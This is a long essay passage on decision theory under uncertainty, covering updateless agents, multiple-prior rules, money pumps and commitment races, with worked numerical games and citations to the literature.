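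One reader proposed using an earlier run to decide how to use the early one. Soto replied that extra stages protect better against harmful information but mean the first decision is made with less knowledge. Soto saw no general solution, but thought some ways of choosing the moment might work well for the situations an agent actually faces. By 2019, Demski suspected in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that updateless theory was "wrong in spirit rather than only in detail".

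### Can an agent learn without losing its advantage?

A reader of Soto's post objected that updatelessness never requires ignorance. On this view, an updateless agent learns by responding to new facts as its earlier self would have wished, so it can study its opponent as closely as it likes. Soto agreed, and said that the danger lies in what the agent lets its actions depend on. The objection does show that an updateless agent need not avoid information, but the agent still needs to know what its earlier self should have wished. In a game of Chicken, an earlier self with a poor prior may have wanted the agent to drive straight at an opponent who was never going to swerve.

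Another reader argued that information should never hurt, because an agent can always choose a policy that ignores it. This is right when policies are judged by the agent's prior. But if the prior is badly wrong, the best policy according to that prior may still be terrible.

A more practical suggestion was to update on everything one can work out by thinking and to be updateless only about observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking, and it wouldn't commit after only a few seconds' reflection. The reader who proposed this accepted that the agent would lose out when the coin is a mathematical fact, but thought such cases rare. Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between computing and observing, and worried more that other agents might not respect it. In Chicken, an agent that can deduce that its opponent has committed to driving straight would swerve, and the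 opponent could count on this. I still think this is the best of the replies, because it deals with the least defensible commitments, those an agent makes because it hasn't thought. It doesn't help when the agent can learn the decisive fact only by observing it.

Another reader pointed out that an opponent can exploit the agent's policy only if it can predict the agent better than chance, which may be difficult or impossible. An agent can make itself harder to predict by using a physical source of randomness, or a procedure that takes far more computation to simulate than to follow. If nobody can tell that the agent is waiting, waiting may do it little harm. But secrecy also makes an early commitment less useful, because a threat to drive straight works only on someone who believes it.

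### An early demand in numbers

We can compare the two rules more easily in an invented game where two firms have to divide a market. One firm, the agent, can either wait or commit to a hard demand that it will maintain whatever it learns. The other firm may be responsive, meaning it adapts to what the agent has done, or it may already have committed to a hard demand of its own. The agent doesn't know which when it chooses its policy.

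| Agent's policy | Payoff against a responsive firm | Payoff against a committed firm |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a hard demand | 3 | −10 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 |

If the agent makes a hard demand, a responsive firm gives way because it knows the agent won't withdraw it, but a committed firm makes a hard demand of its own and a price war follows. If the agent waits, a responsive firm agrees to an even division and a committed firm gets what it demands.

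The agent would like to make a hard demand of responsive firms and back down before committed ones, for payoffs of 3 and 0 respectively. That policy can't earn those payoffs, as Soto's example of Chicken illustrates. If a responsive firm knew that the agent would back down when refused, it would have no reason to give way.

Let $q$ be the probability that the other firm has already committed, and suppose for now that it doesn't depend on what the agent does. The two policies are then worth

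$$V_q(\text{commit}) = 3(1-q) - 10q = 3 - 13q, \qquad V_q(\text{wait}) = 1 - q.$$

Committing is better if $3 - 13q > 1 - q$, which means that $q$ is below 1/6.

| Probability of a committed firm ($q$) | Value of committing | Value of waiting | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.74 | 0.98 | Commit |
| 0.05 | 2.35 | 0.95 | Commit |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 0.90 | Commit |
| 0.4 | −2.20 | 0.60 | Wait |
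| 0.5 | −3.50 | 0.50 | Wait |

An updateless agent whose prior has $q = 0.1$ therefore commits. If it then learns that the other firm has also committed, it still goes ahead with the price war, although it would have waited had it known this earlier. Under its prior, the expected gain from the nine cases in ten in which the other firm gives way outweighs the expected loss from a price war.

An agent with many models can make the same commitment only if it can keep it. Once the other firm turns out to be committed, backing down is worth 0 and holding firm is worth −10 under every updated model. Under both step-level unanimity and Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent therefore backs down, just as it refuses to pay Omega after tails. A responsive firm that foresaw this would not give way. To keep the commitment, the agent needs either resolute choice or an outside device, such as a contract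 with heavy penalties for retreating. With either in place, the rules compare as follows.

| Models of $q$ | Updateless agent that averages the models | Permissive version | Default version, if the default is to wait | Default version, if the default is to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 only | Commits | Commits | Commits | Stays committed |
| 0.05 and 0.4 | Commits if the weight on 0.05 is above 2/3 | May do either | Waits | Stays committed |
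| 0.02 and 0.1 | Commits | Commits | Commits | Stays committed |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | Waits | Waits | Waits | Switches to waiting |

Suppose $q$ is 0.05 in one model and 0.4 in another. Committing is better than waiting by 1.4 under the first model and worse by 2.8 under the second, so the permissive agent is permitted to commit. An updateless agent may be more cautious. If it gives the models equal weight, it acts as though $q$ were 0.225 and waits. It commits only if it gives the first model more than twice the weight of the second.

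With models of 0.02 and 0.1, every version commits. Suppose half of all such firms have in fact already committed. Committing is then worth −3.5 and waiting 0.5, so each of these agents does 4 worse than if it had waited. An updateless agent with $q = 0.1$ has the same loss. The second model gives no protection because both models' probabilities are too low.

### How wide a set, and which default?

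Disagreement between models prevents early commitment only if at least one model favours waiting and the agent's default is to wait. Having many models does not guarantee the first condition. An agent could hold a thousand models with $q$ between 0.001 and 0.16 and still commit, because every model with $q$ below 1/6 favours committing.

The position of the threshold depends on the stakes. If committing gains $g$ against a responsive firm and loses $\ell$ against a committed one, both compared with waiting, the agent should commit when

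$$q < \frac{g}{g+\ell}.$$

Here $g$ is 2 and $\ell$ is 10, so the threshold is 1/6. If a price war cost 100, the threshold would fall to 2/102, or just under 0.02. Waiting would then be better under both models in the set, 0.02 and 0.1, so every version of the rule would select it. Even a narrow set can therefore prevent a hasty commitment if a clash would be costly enough and the agent's estimate of that cost is roughly right.

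The second condition needs a justification from outside the rule. According to *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), Bewley introduced inertia to prevent an agent from making a series of mutually inconsistent decisions. An agent that always stays committed avoids this as well as one that always waits.

Waiting seems the natural default for an agent that hasn't yet bound itself to anything, while a firm with a long-standing policy of never offering discounts may treat that policy as its default and wait only if waiting does better under every model. With models of 0.05 and 0.4, two firms with the same beliefs and payoffs will do opposite things because their histories differ. There is a fair argument for making waiting the default in this game, because an agent that waits never risks the −10. But that argument depends on the payoffs, and it would support making commitment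 the default for an agent whose worst outcome came from waiting.

### What waiting costs

Waiting can also hurt the agent, which gets 1 when it could have had 3 if the firm was responsive all along. On average, waiting lowers the agent's payoff by 1.4 if the model with $q = 0.05$ is right and raises it by 2.8 if the model with $q = 0.4$ is right. Waiting is therefore better unless the optimistic model is more than twice as likely to be right as the pessimistic one. An agent that declines to put weights on its models can't make this comparison, so it follows its default regardless of which option the comparison would have favored.

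The calculation so far has also been kind to waiting, because it assumed that the other firm doesn't react to it. If a responsive firm can see that the agent is waiting and will yield, it may commit to a hard demand itself. Let $q_c$ be the probability of facing a committed firm if the agent commits, and $q_w$ the probability if it waits. Committing is then better when

$$q_c < \frac{2 + q_w}{13}.$$

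If every firm that sees the agent waiting takes advantage of it, $q_w$ is 1 and the threshold rises from 1/6 to 3/13, or about 0.23. A model with $q_c = 0.2$ now favours committing, whereas a model with $q = 0.2$ favoured waiting when the other firm did not react. The more easily others can see that an agent is waiting, the higher $q_c$ must be for a model to favour waiting.

However, average payoffs can make commitment look safer than it is. An agent that commits in ten separate encounters with $q = 0.1$ gains 17 on average, against 9 for waiting, but it has a 65% chance of at least one price war. If a single price war would bankrupt it, the average is a poor guide to whether it should commit. Soto notes that gamblers who limit their stakes tend to outlast those who maximise their expected wealth, and suggests that agents that respond to what they learn might similarly outlast those that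 bet everything on their prior. But Soto also warns that agents that always give way may lose most of their resources to those that exploit them.

The default agent can also fail to act on what it observes over repeated encounters. Suppose it meets a long series of firms, each of which has committed with the same probability $q$, and none of which knows how the agent has behaved before. Its models again set $q$ at 0.05 and 0.4, and its default is to wait. It might plan to wait at first and start committing if nearly all the firms turn out to be responsive. Under the 0.4 model, though, a long run of responsive firms is just luck, so committing still has an expected payoff 2.8 lower than waiting in every encounter. Any plan that might lead the agent to commit is therefore worse than always waiting under that model, so the agent waits forever. If $q$ is really 0.05, its expected payoff is 1.4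 lower per encounter than if it committed.

An agent whose default is to commit has the opposite problem. Even if 40 of the first 100 firms start a price war, under the 0.05 model this is bad luck and committing is still better next time. Waiting is therefore never better under every model, so the agent keeps committing and loses an average of 2.8 per encounter compared with waiting.

An updateless agent that gives the two models equal weight handles the series better. Its best policy is to wait in the first two encounters and commit in the third if both firms were responsive, because two such results raise the weight on the 0.05 model from 0.5 to about 0.71, above the threshold of 2/3. Under the same policy, it goes back to waiting if committed firms then turn up often enough. An agent with many models could get a similar result by discarding any model that has predicted badly, but it would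 have to decide how badly a model may predict before being discarded, and the unanimity test doesn't specify this.

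## What happens when a fallback rule decides the cases without unanimity?

When the models disagree, the permissive version of unanimity leaves the choice open and the default version keeps the status quo. An agent can instead add a second rule, usually a comparison of worst cases, to rank the options that unanimity leaves unranked. The agent then always has an answer, but it may foresee that learning something would lead it to give up an option it now prefers, and so pay to avoid learning it.

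### Unanimity first, worst case second

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, study a decision maker, such as a government, who consults a group of experts, each corresponding to one model. If the experts are unanimous, the government follows them. If they disagree, it chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility across the experts is highest. In the first section's example, where A was worth (4, 1) and B was worth (3, 3), the models disagree, so the government compares A's minimum of 1 with B's minimum of 3 and chooses B.

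The two stages can't contradict each other. Suppose policy $f$ beats policy $g$ in each of finitely many models, and let $p^*$ be the model in which $f$ does worst. Then

$$\min_p V_p(f) = V_{p^*}(f) > V_{p^*}(g) \ge \min_p V_p(g),$$

so $f$ also has the better worst case. An agent that follows the two-stage rule therefore behaves as if it ranked everything by worst case from the start.

A theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and others, which Bastianello and colleagues build on, explains why someone might adopt this fallback. If an agent wants a complete ranking that respects unanimity, and also prefers a sure outcome to any gamble that some model rates below that outcome, then it must rank options by their worst cases. The second condition, called Default to Certainty, causes the problem in the next example.

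### Learning whether two events match

Let $H$ be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let $U$ be an event the agent knows little about, such as a certain hill containing copper. The agent's models give $U$ a probability $u$ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and all of them treat the two events as independent. Someone is about to tell the agent whether $H$ and $U$ match, meaning that both occur or neither does.

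Every model gives a match the probability $0.5u + 0.5(1-u) = 0.5$. After the answer, the probability of heads is

$$p(H \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.5u}{0.5} = u, \qquad p(H \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{0.5(1-u)}{0.5} = 1-u.$$

Before the answer, all the models assigned heads a probability of one half. After either answer, their probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.8. This is called dilation, and the agent has made no error in updating. If you learn that the coin landed heads if and only if there is copper in the hill, you should be as unsure about the coin as you are about the copper.

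The agent now holds a bet that pays 100 on heads, and it can swap the bet for a sure 40 after it hears the answer.

| Option | Worst case before the answer | Worst case after a match | Worst case after no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Sure 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Before the agent hears the answer, the bet is worth 50 in every model, so keeping it is unanimously better than taking the 40. After either answer, the bet's value ranges from 20 to 80 across the models, so there is no unanimity and the agent takes the 40 under the fallback rule. The agent can work out beforehand that it will end up with 40 if it hears the answer and a bet worth 50 if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to 10 to avoid hearing the answer, or for a contract that stopped it from swapping the bet for the 40.

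The bet looks bad after a match because of the model with $u = 0.2$, and bad after a mismatch because of the model with $u = 0.8$. No single model makes it look bad after both answers. When the agent evaluates the bet in advance, it has to use the same model for both possible answers, but afterwards it can use a different model for each:

$$\min_u\,[50u + 50(1-u)] = 50, \qquad \min_u 50u + \min_u 50(1-u) = 10 + 10 = 20.$$

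Unanimity compares each model's verdict only with that model's own update, so it never mixes models in this way. Accordingly, Bastianello and colleagues find no inconsistency in unanimity alone.

Under the permissive version, the agent may swap after the answer but doesn't have to. Its whole plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Value under a model with probability $u$ | Range over the models |
|---|---|---|
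| Keep the bet | 50 | 50 |
| Swap only after a match | $70 - 50u$ | 30 to 60 |
| Swap only after no match | $20 + 50u$ | 30 to 60 |
| Swap after either answer | 40 | 40 |

In every model, always keeping the bet does better than swapping it after either answer, so ex ante unanimity forbids the last plan and permits the other three. A permissive agent that judges one step at a time could still follow the last plan, much as it could refuse both of Elga's bets. The worst-case agent is certain to follow that plan unless it binds itself or uses resolute choice.

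Not every fallback has this effect. An agent that settled disagreements by averaging its models would have a single prior, so it would have no reason to avoid the answer when no predictor is involved.

### A money pump for complete preferences

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, show that the problem extends well beyond the worst-case rule. Their agent prefers a bet on $H$ to the same bet on $U$, and also prefers a bet against $H$ to the same bet against $U$. Many people have preferences like these when they know the odds of one event but not the other. In the proof, the agent also learns whether the two events match, and the argument uses what the agent would prefer after learning that they don't.

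1. Suppose it would then rather bet against $H$ than on $H$. When the events don't match, a bet on $U$ pays exactly what a bet against $H$ pays, so the agent now prefers betting on $U$ to betting on $H$. Had the events matched, those two bets would have paid the same and it would have been indifferent. Whatever it hears, it finds the bet on $U$ at least as good as the bet on $H$, although it preferred the bet on $H$ beforehand.
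2. Suppose instead that it finds betting on $H$ at least as good as betting against $H$. When the events don't match, a bet against $U$ pays what a bet on $H$ pays. By the same reasoning, the agent finds the bet against $U$ at least as good as the bet against $H$ whatever it hears, although it preferred the bet against $H$ beforehand.

Either way, the agent can foresee losing a preference it now holds, and a trader can charge it to prevent the loss. The worst-case agent from the matching example might hold a bet that pays 100 if the coin lands tails, minus a fee of 1. The trader offers to withhold the answer for another 1. If the agent declines, it will hear the answer and may then swap its bet for one that pays 100 if there is no copper.

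Before the answer, the agent's own bet has a worst case of 49 and the copper bet has a worst case of 20. After either answer, their worst cases are 19 and 20, so the agent would swap. It foresees this and pays the second fee, which leaves it with a bet whose worst case is 48. It could have kept the bet with a worst case of 49 by turning down every offer.

An agent that doesn't look ahead loses money in a different way. Suppose it starts with the copper bet plus a bonus of 1. It trades this for the tails bet minus 1, learns the answer, and then trades back for the copper bet without the bonus.

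The argument doesn't require the agent to have a set of models at all, but it does need several assumptions:

- The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after it learns something, and its preferences over final outcomes don't change.
- After learning a fact, it compares bets only by what they pay in the situations that remain possible. Elga and Gustafsson call this Learning Elimination.
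- A small penalty always makes a bet worse, and some penalty is small enough not to reverse a given preference.
- The agent knows its own preferences and the offers to come, and in the main version it takes its later choices into account.

Elga and Gustafsson's money pump assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to ex ante unanimity alone. The bet on heads is worth 50 and the bet on copper is worth between 20 and 80, so an agent that uses only unanimity doesn't prefer either. Elga and Gustafsson leave incomplete preferences to Gustafsson's other money pumps, such as the series of four offers described earlier. An agent with many models therefore faces one kind of money pump if it leaves gaps in its ranking and another if it fills them by comparing worst cases.

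Learning Elimination seems the most contestable of the assumptions. Elga and Gustafsson defend it with a lottery in which one number from 1 to 500 wins. Once you know that the winning number is 5 or 18, you only need to check what your tickets pay on 5 and 18. That is hard to dispute for lottery tickets, but an updateless agent that pays Omega after tails cares about what it would have received on heads. Anyone who accepts that behaviour rejects the assumption. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that one would have to answer many objections before inferring irrationality from exploitability.

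### Does the adversary choose before or after the observation?

A worst-case agent might be better off ignoring an answer if hearing it makes the agent do worse. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which ones or by how much.

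Suppose that 10% of such patients have tuberculosis. A doctor who ignores the address and always diagnoses flu is wrong 10% of the time. If the doctor instead updates every model on the address, the probability of tuberculosis ranges from 0 to 1 across the models. Each diagnosis is then certain to be wrong under some model, so a doctor following the worst-case rule tosses a coin, which is wrong half the time whichever model is true. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the address has the best worst case, judged before the doctor sees the address, provided the set contains every possible relation between address and disease and the harm of a wrong diagnosis doesn't depend on the address.

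Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the conflict between choosing before and after an observation by imagining a bookie who picks the model that hurts the agent most. If the bookie must pick before anyone sees the observation, the agent should choose the policy with the best worst case in advance and keep to it. If the bookie can pick after the observation, the agent should update every model and then apply the worst-case rule. Each recommendation is right for its own game, and an agent that seems to change its mind does so because it has switched games partway through.

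In the matching example, a bookie who has to fix $u$ beforehand can't push the value of the bet below 50. A bookie who hears the answer first can set $u$ to 0.2 after a match and 0.8 after a mismatch, which reduces the bet's value to 20 and makes the sure 40 the better choice.

Most agents don't face a bookie, as Grünwald and Halpern say. They use the worst-case rule because they don't know which model is right. But the two games still help show which calculation fits a given problem. The copper is either in the hill or not, and its probability doesn't change in response to who hears about the match. The game in which the bookie moves early describes this case better, so the agent should keep its bet. An agent facing a real opponent who can respond to the news may be in the other game.

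Ignoring the news doesn't always solve the problem, though. Grünwald and Halpern's counterexample is a version of the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two to show a goat. You may then switch, at a small cost $\epsilon$. You don't know how the host chooses a door when the car is behind door 1.

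Judged in advance, always switching has the best worst case, because it wins the car two times in three however the host chooses. If you ignore which door the host opened, you still give every door one chance in three, so the cost of switching makes you stay. If you update every model, the probability that the car is behind your own door ranges from 0 to 1/2, and under the worst-case rule you switch with probability $1/(2+\epsilon)$, slightly less than half the time. Neither method finds the best policy, because you have to compare whole policies to find it.

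### Enlarging the set until the two moments agree

Bastianello and colleagues want the agent to go on using the worst-case rule after it learns something, so they change its set of models instead. Suppose the agent will learn which of the events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ has occurred. The repair adds every distribution of the form

$$q(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_0(E_i)\, p_i(s \mid E_i), \qquad p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n \in P.$$

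Each new model takes the probabilities of the answers from one old model, $p_0$, and the beliefs after each answer from any old model, possibly a different one for each answer. A set that already contains all these combinations is called rectangular. With a rectangular set, an agent that judges in advance can also combine the worst model for one answer with the worst model for another, so it reaches the same verdict before and after learning the answer. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider established this consistency result for the worst-case rule. Bastianello and colleagues show that the enlarged set is the largest one that preserves both the range of probabilities for the answers and the range of beliefs after each answer.

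In the matching example, the new models include one that gives heads a probability of 0.2 after either answer. The fair coin's probability of heads now ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 even before the answer, so the bet has a worst case of 20 and the agent would take the sure 40 immediately. The agent no longer changes its mind, because it now chooses at the outset the option that every original model ranked lower.

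The enlarged set also stops Elga and Gustafsson's pump. Bets on heads and on copper now have the same worst case, so the agent no longer has the preference that starts the pump. But the agent may still want to avoid the answer, because the repair depends on what it will learn. If the agent enlarges the set only when an answer is coming, it values the bet at 50 when it will be told nothing and at 20 when it will be told the answer.

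More models also mean more disagreement. Bastianello and colleagues illustrate this with a new virus that could be extremely deadly, an ordinary flu or a false alarm. The experts all agree that there is a 1/3 chance that it is extremely deadly, but their probabilities for a false alarm range from 1/90 to 59/90. The government will be popular if it locks the country down and the virus is deadly, or if it keeps the country open and the virus isn't deadly. Every expert therefore favours staying open, which has a 2/3 chance of making the government popular, against 1/3 for a lockdown.

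Before the government has to act, it will learn whether the virus is the ordinary flu. If it isn't, the experts' updated probabilities that the virus is deadly range from about 0.34 to 0.97, and the worst-case rule favours a lockdown, which reverses its original verdict. The repair removes the reversal by changing that original verdict.

| Set of models, before any news | Probability that the virus is deadly | Worst case for a lockdown | Worst case for staying open | Choice |
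|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Stay open |
| Enlarged set | 0.12 to 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.04 | Lock down |

Bastianello and colleagues regard the extra caution as an appropriate response to the uncertainty that the partial news will create. But the figure of 0.96 comes from a combination of beliefs that none of the experts holds. It joins one expert's probability of flu, 1/90, to another's beliefs about a virus that isn't flu. The first expert thinks a false alarm is the most likely explanation, while the second thinks it's almost impossible. It's hard to see why this combination should override a point on which all the experts agree.

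A rectangular set also prevents the agent from learning which model to trust. Grünwald and Halpern give an example with two models of a signal and an outcome. With their parameter $\epsilon$ set to 0.01, the first model gives the signal a probability of 0.99 and makes the outcome almost certain after the signal. The second gives the signal a probability of 0.01 and makes the outcome very unlikely after it. Seeing the signal would ordinarily be strong evidence for the first model. But the enlarged set includes a model in which the signal was likely and the outcome is still very unlikely, so the signal tells the agent very little about the outcome.

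An agent that uses unanimity alone doesn't need this repair and would be worse off with it. The enlarged set includes models in which keeping the bet on heads doesn't beat swapping it after either answer, so Dynamic Strong Maximality would no longer rule out swapping, the worse plan.

### Letting the plan shape the update

The alternative is to keep the set unchanged and change how the agent updates. In Hanany and Klibanoff's (2007) *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, the agent chooses a plan by its worst case and then updates only some of its models, selected so that the plan still looks best. In the matching example, an agent could do this by dropping every model with $u$ below 0.4 after a match and every model with $u$ above 0.6 after a mismatch. The bet would then have a worst case of 40 after either answer, and the agent would have no reason to swap.

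Under this method, an agent's beliefs depend on its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's example is an urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black and the other 80 red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent can bet on black or on red after hearing whether the drawn ball is yellow. If a yellow ball pays nothing, the best plan in advance is to bet on black, because its probability is known. If a yellow ball pays the prize whichever bet the agent chooses, the best plan is to bet on red, because the probability that the ball is red or yellow is known. Once the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, it faces the same two bets in both cases. It could still follow either plan by keeping only the model that makes black and red equally likely, because it would then be indifferent between the bets. But Hanany and Klibanoff also consider a third option, which pays slightly more than half the prize if the ball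 is black or red. With that option available, no single model supports both plans, so the agent must keep models that favour black in the first case and models that favour red in the second.

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision from AI alignment research, the agent keeps its models and also records the expected value that each assigned to the possibilities that didn't happen. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) uses the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst case, and the agent chooses the policy that does best against Murphy.

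They illustrate the update with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails helps in the first environment and makes no difference in the second, so the agent plans to do that. After heads, the two environments favor different answers, so the agent still needs a way to choose.

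| Answer after heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first number in each sum is what the agent would have expected to earn from the tails branch. If it dropped those numbers, each answer would earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the agent would be indifferent between them. By keeping them, it answers "tails", as it would have planned before the toss. Aryal and colleagues implemented this step, which violates Learning Elimination because payoffs in a situation that the agent has ruled out still affect its choice. They also let an infra-Bayesian agent average over hypotheses to which it can assign probabilities, so that it applies the worst-case rule only to the rest.

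The theory handles predictors with the Nirvana trick. Each model contains a fixed prediction of the agent's policy, and the agent receives an infinite reward if it does anything the model failed to predict. Murphy, who picks the worst model for the agent, therefore always picks one whose prediction is correct, so the agent pays in counterfactual mugging. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* extends the treatment to agents that face such problems repeatedly, including counterfactual mugging and several versions of Newcomb's problem.

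An infra-Bayesian agent is thus close to an updateless one, but it uses the worst case over many models instead of the average under one prior. In the matching example, it keeps its bet after a match, because keeping is worth $50u + 50(1-u) = 50$ in every model and swapping is worth as little as 30. But this calculation assumes that it would also have kept the bet after a mismatch. If it would have swapped after a mismatch, keeping the bet after a match would have a worst case of 30 and swapping would be worth 40, so by the same method it would swap.

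## Can an opponent who commits first exploit either rule?

In Chicken, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees this and would rather lose than crash. Both rules rank whole policies in advance, so an agent that follows either one could decide beforehand to drive straight even if its opponent has thrown out the wheel. The right choice depends on how many opponents this policy would deter from throwing out their wheels and how many would do so anyway.

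### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, described the general problem in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*. It arises for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation worth protecting. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can get far more than the other.

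An agent counts as committing first if its opponent learns of its commitment before settling on a policy. The opponent can learn of the commitment by predicting it, so an agent that others predict well may count as committing first even if it acts last.

The second agent's knowledge hurts it because, as Soto pointed out, others can exploit a driver who responds to what they do. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that the agents would collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner.

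Kokotajlo writes that becoming updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once", because it fixes the agent's response to every later discovery. In the discussion under the post, Kokotajlo added that an updateless agent is still both a bully and a coward. Its best policy is to threaten others if its prior makes it likely that they will give in, and to give in to certain opponents if its prior makes it likely that they have already committed. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that the resolution couldn't be made binding. An AI system that can rewrite its own code might be able to make such a resolution binding.

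Two agents can also commit without knowing what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. The first objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they have 10 units to divide, and the first system can't use more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 3.33 and the second 6.67, which is two thirds of the most each could have had. If each insists on the share it considers fair, they demand 11.67 units in total, and each looks like a bully to the other.

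Some readers of the post doubted that such races need to happen. A commitment works only if the other side learns of it, so a driver can defeat the steering wheel trick by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, as it was in Bostrom's example. Another reader suggested making commitments with exceptions, which would lapse if the agent turned out to be ignorant of something important. But while working out which exceptions to include, the agent may realise that a certain opponent will threaten it whatever it commits to, and add an exception that lets that opponent win.

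### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented a forerunner of updateless theory called timeless decision theory, answered Kokotajlo that races happen only between agents that react foolishly to commitments. Yudkowsky's example is the Ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of \$10 and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Suppose you think \$5 is fair and someone demands \$6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. In general, you accept a demand for $d$ dollars with a probability just under $5/d$, so the person who made it expects just under

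$$d \times \frac{5}{d} = 5.$$

| Demand | Probability of accepting | Average for the person demanding | Average for you |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$5 | 1 | \$5 | \$5 |
| \$6 | just under 0.83 | just under \$5 | about \$3.33 |
| \$8 | just under 0.63 | just under \$5 | about \$1.25 |
| \$9 | just under 0.56 | just under \$5 | about \$0.56 |

Nobody who understands this policy can gain by committing to a larger demand, however early. If somebody commits to \$9 anyway, you still get something on average, whereas refusing every unfair demand would get you nothing.

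The method also works in Chicken if the players know each other's payoffs. Suppose each driver gets −100 in a crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If they toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, each expects 2. If you swerve with probability $y$ when the other driver has committed to going straight, that driver expects $5y - 100(1-y) = 105y - 100$. This is less than 2 if $y$ is below about 0.971, so you can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the other driver no reason to commit. If the other driver commits anyway, your average payoff is −3.97, compared with −1 if you always swerved.

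Dai was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thought others had got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what to do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai also thought it plausible that everyone would just try to win the races as cleverly as they could, or would mix racing with trade. Kokotajlo agreed that there may be no simple algorithm that handles these situations well. Kokotajlo suggested that an agent should keep learning about most things but put off thinking about what hostile opponents might do until it has found a good way to bargain.

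The method also needs an idea of fairness to start from, and the other player can have their own. One commenter imagined an opponent who checks what you consider fair and punishes you in proportion to how far it is from their own view. If you adapt to that incentive, you adopt their idea of fairness. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents won't reward attempts to outthink them and will refuse anyone who tries. The commenter accepted that refusal is bad for the opponent, but pointed out that the agent who refuses loses too.

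DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that the protection you get from refusing unfair demands depends on your opponent choosing a best response to your policy. But you deliberately avoided choosing a best response to theirs, so that they couldn't exploit you, and they may have reasoned in the same way. I find this a convincing objection to the claim that this policy ends commitment races, though it still looks much better than giving in every time.

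Suppose a share $r$ of opponents respond to your policy and the rest have committed to demanding \$9. If you accept anything, everyone demands \$9 and you get \$1. If you follow Yudkowsky's policy, the responsive opponents demand \$5 and you get $5r + 0.56(1-r)$ on average, which is more than \$1 once $r$ exceeds about 0.1. If you refused every demand above \$5, $r$ would need to exceed 0.2. So an updateless agent would prefer Yudkowsky's policy to accepting anything unless its prior made about 90% or more of opponents unresponsive, and ex ante unanimity would also favor it if $r$ exceeded about 0.1 in every model.

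### Can an updateless agent simply refuse to be bullied?

Several commenters thought that updateless agents shouldn't get into commitment races. Such an agent can learn of a commitment without giving in to it, so it might respond by going straight often enough to make the other driver regret committing. It also doesn't need to hurry, because it can wait until it faces a threat and then work out what it would have been best to commit to.

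Kokotajlo found it hard to specify the earlier self whose wishes the agent follows. If that self has most of the agent's present knowledge, it already knows that the threat is coming and will choose to give in. If it has too little, it will choose commitments that look stupid in retrospect. Kokotajlo knew of several ways to decide how much the earlier self should know, but recalled that each failed in some case.

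In a game invented to help show what the earlier self should choose, an agent can either refuse demands or yield to them. Responsive opponents learn the agent's policy before they act, and a policy of refusing deters them from making a demand. Committed opponents make their demand regardless of the agent's policy.

| Agent's policy | Payoff against a responsive opponent | Payoff against a committed opponent |
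|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | −10 |
| Yield | 0 | 0 |

If a share $r$ of opponents are responsive, the two policies are worth

$$V_r(\text{refuse}) = r - 10(1-r) = 11r - 10, \qquad V_r(\text{yield}) = 0.$$

Refusing is therefore better only if $r$ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Responsive share ($r$) | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.50 | Yield |
| 0.8 | −1.20 | Yield |
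| 0.95 | 0.45 | Refuse |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | Refuse |

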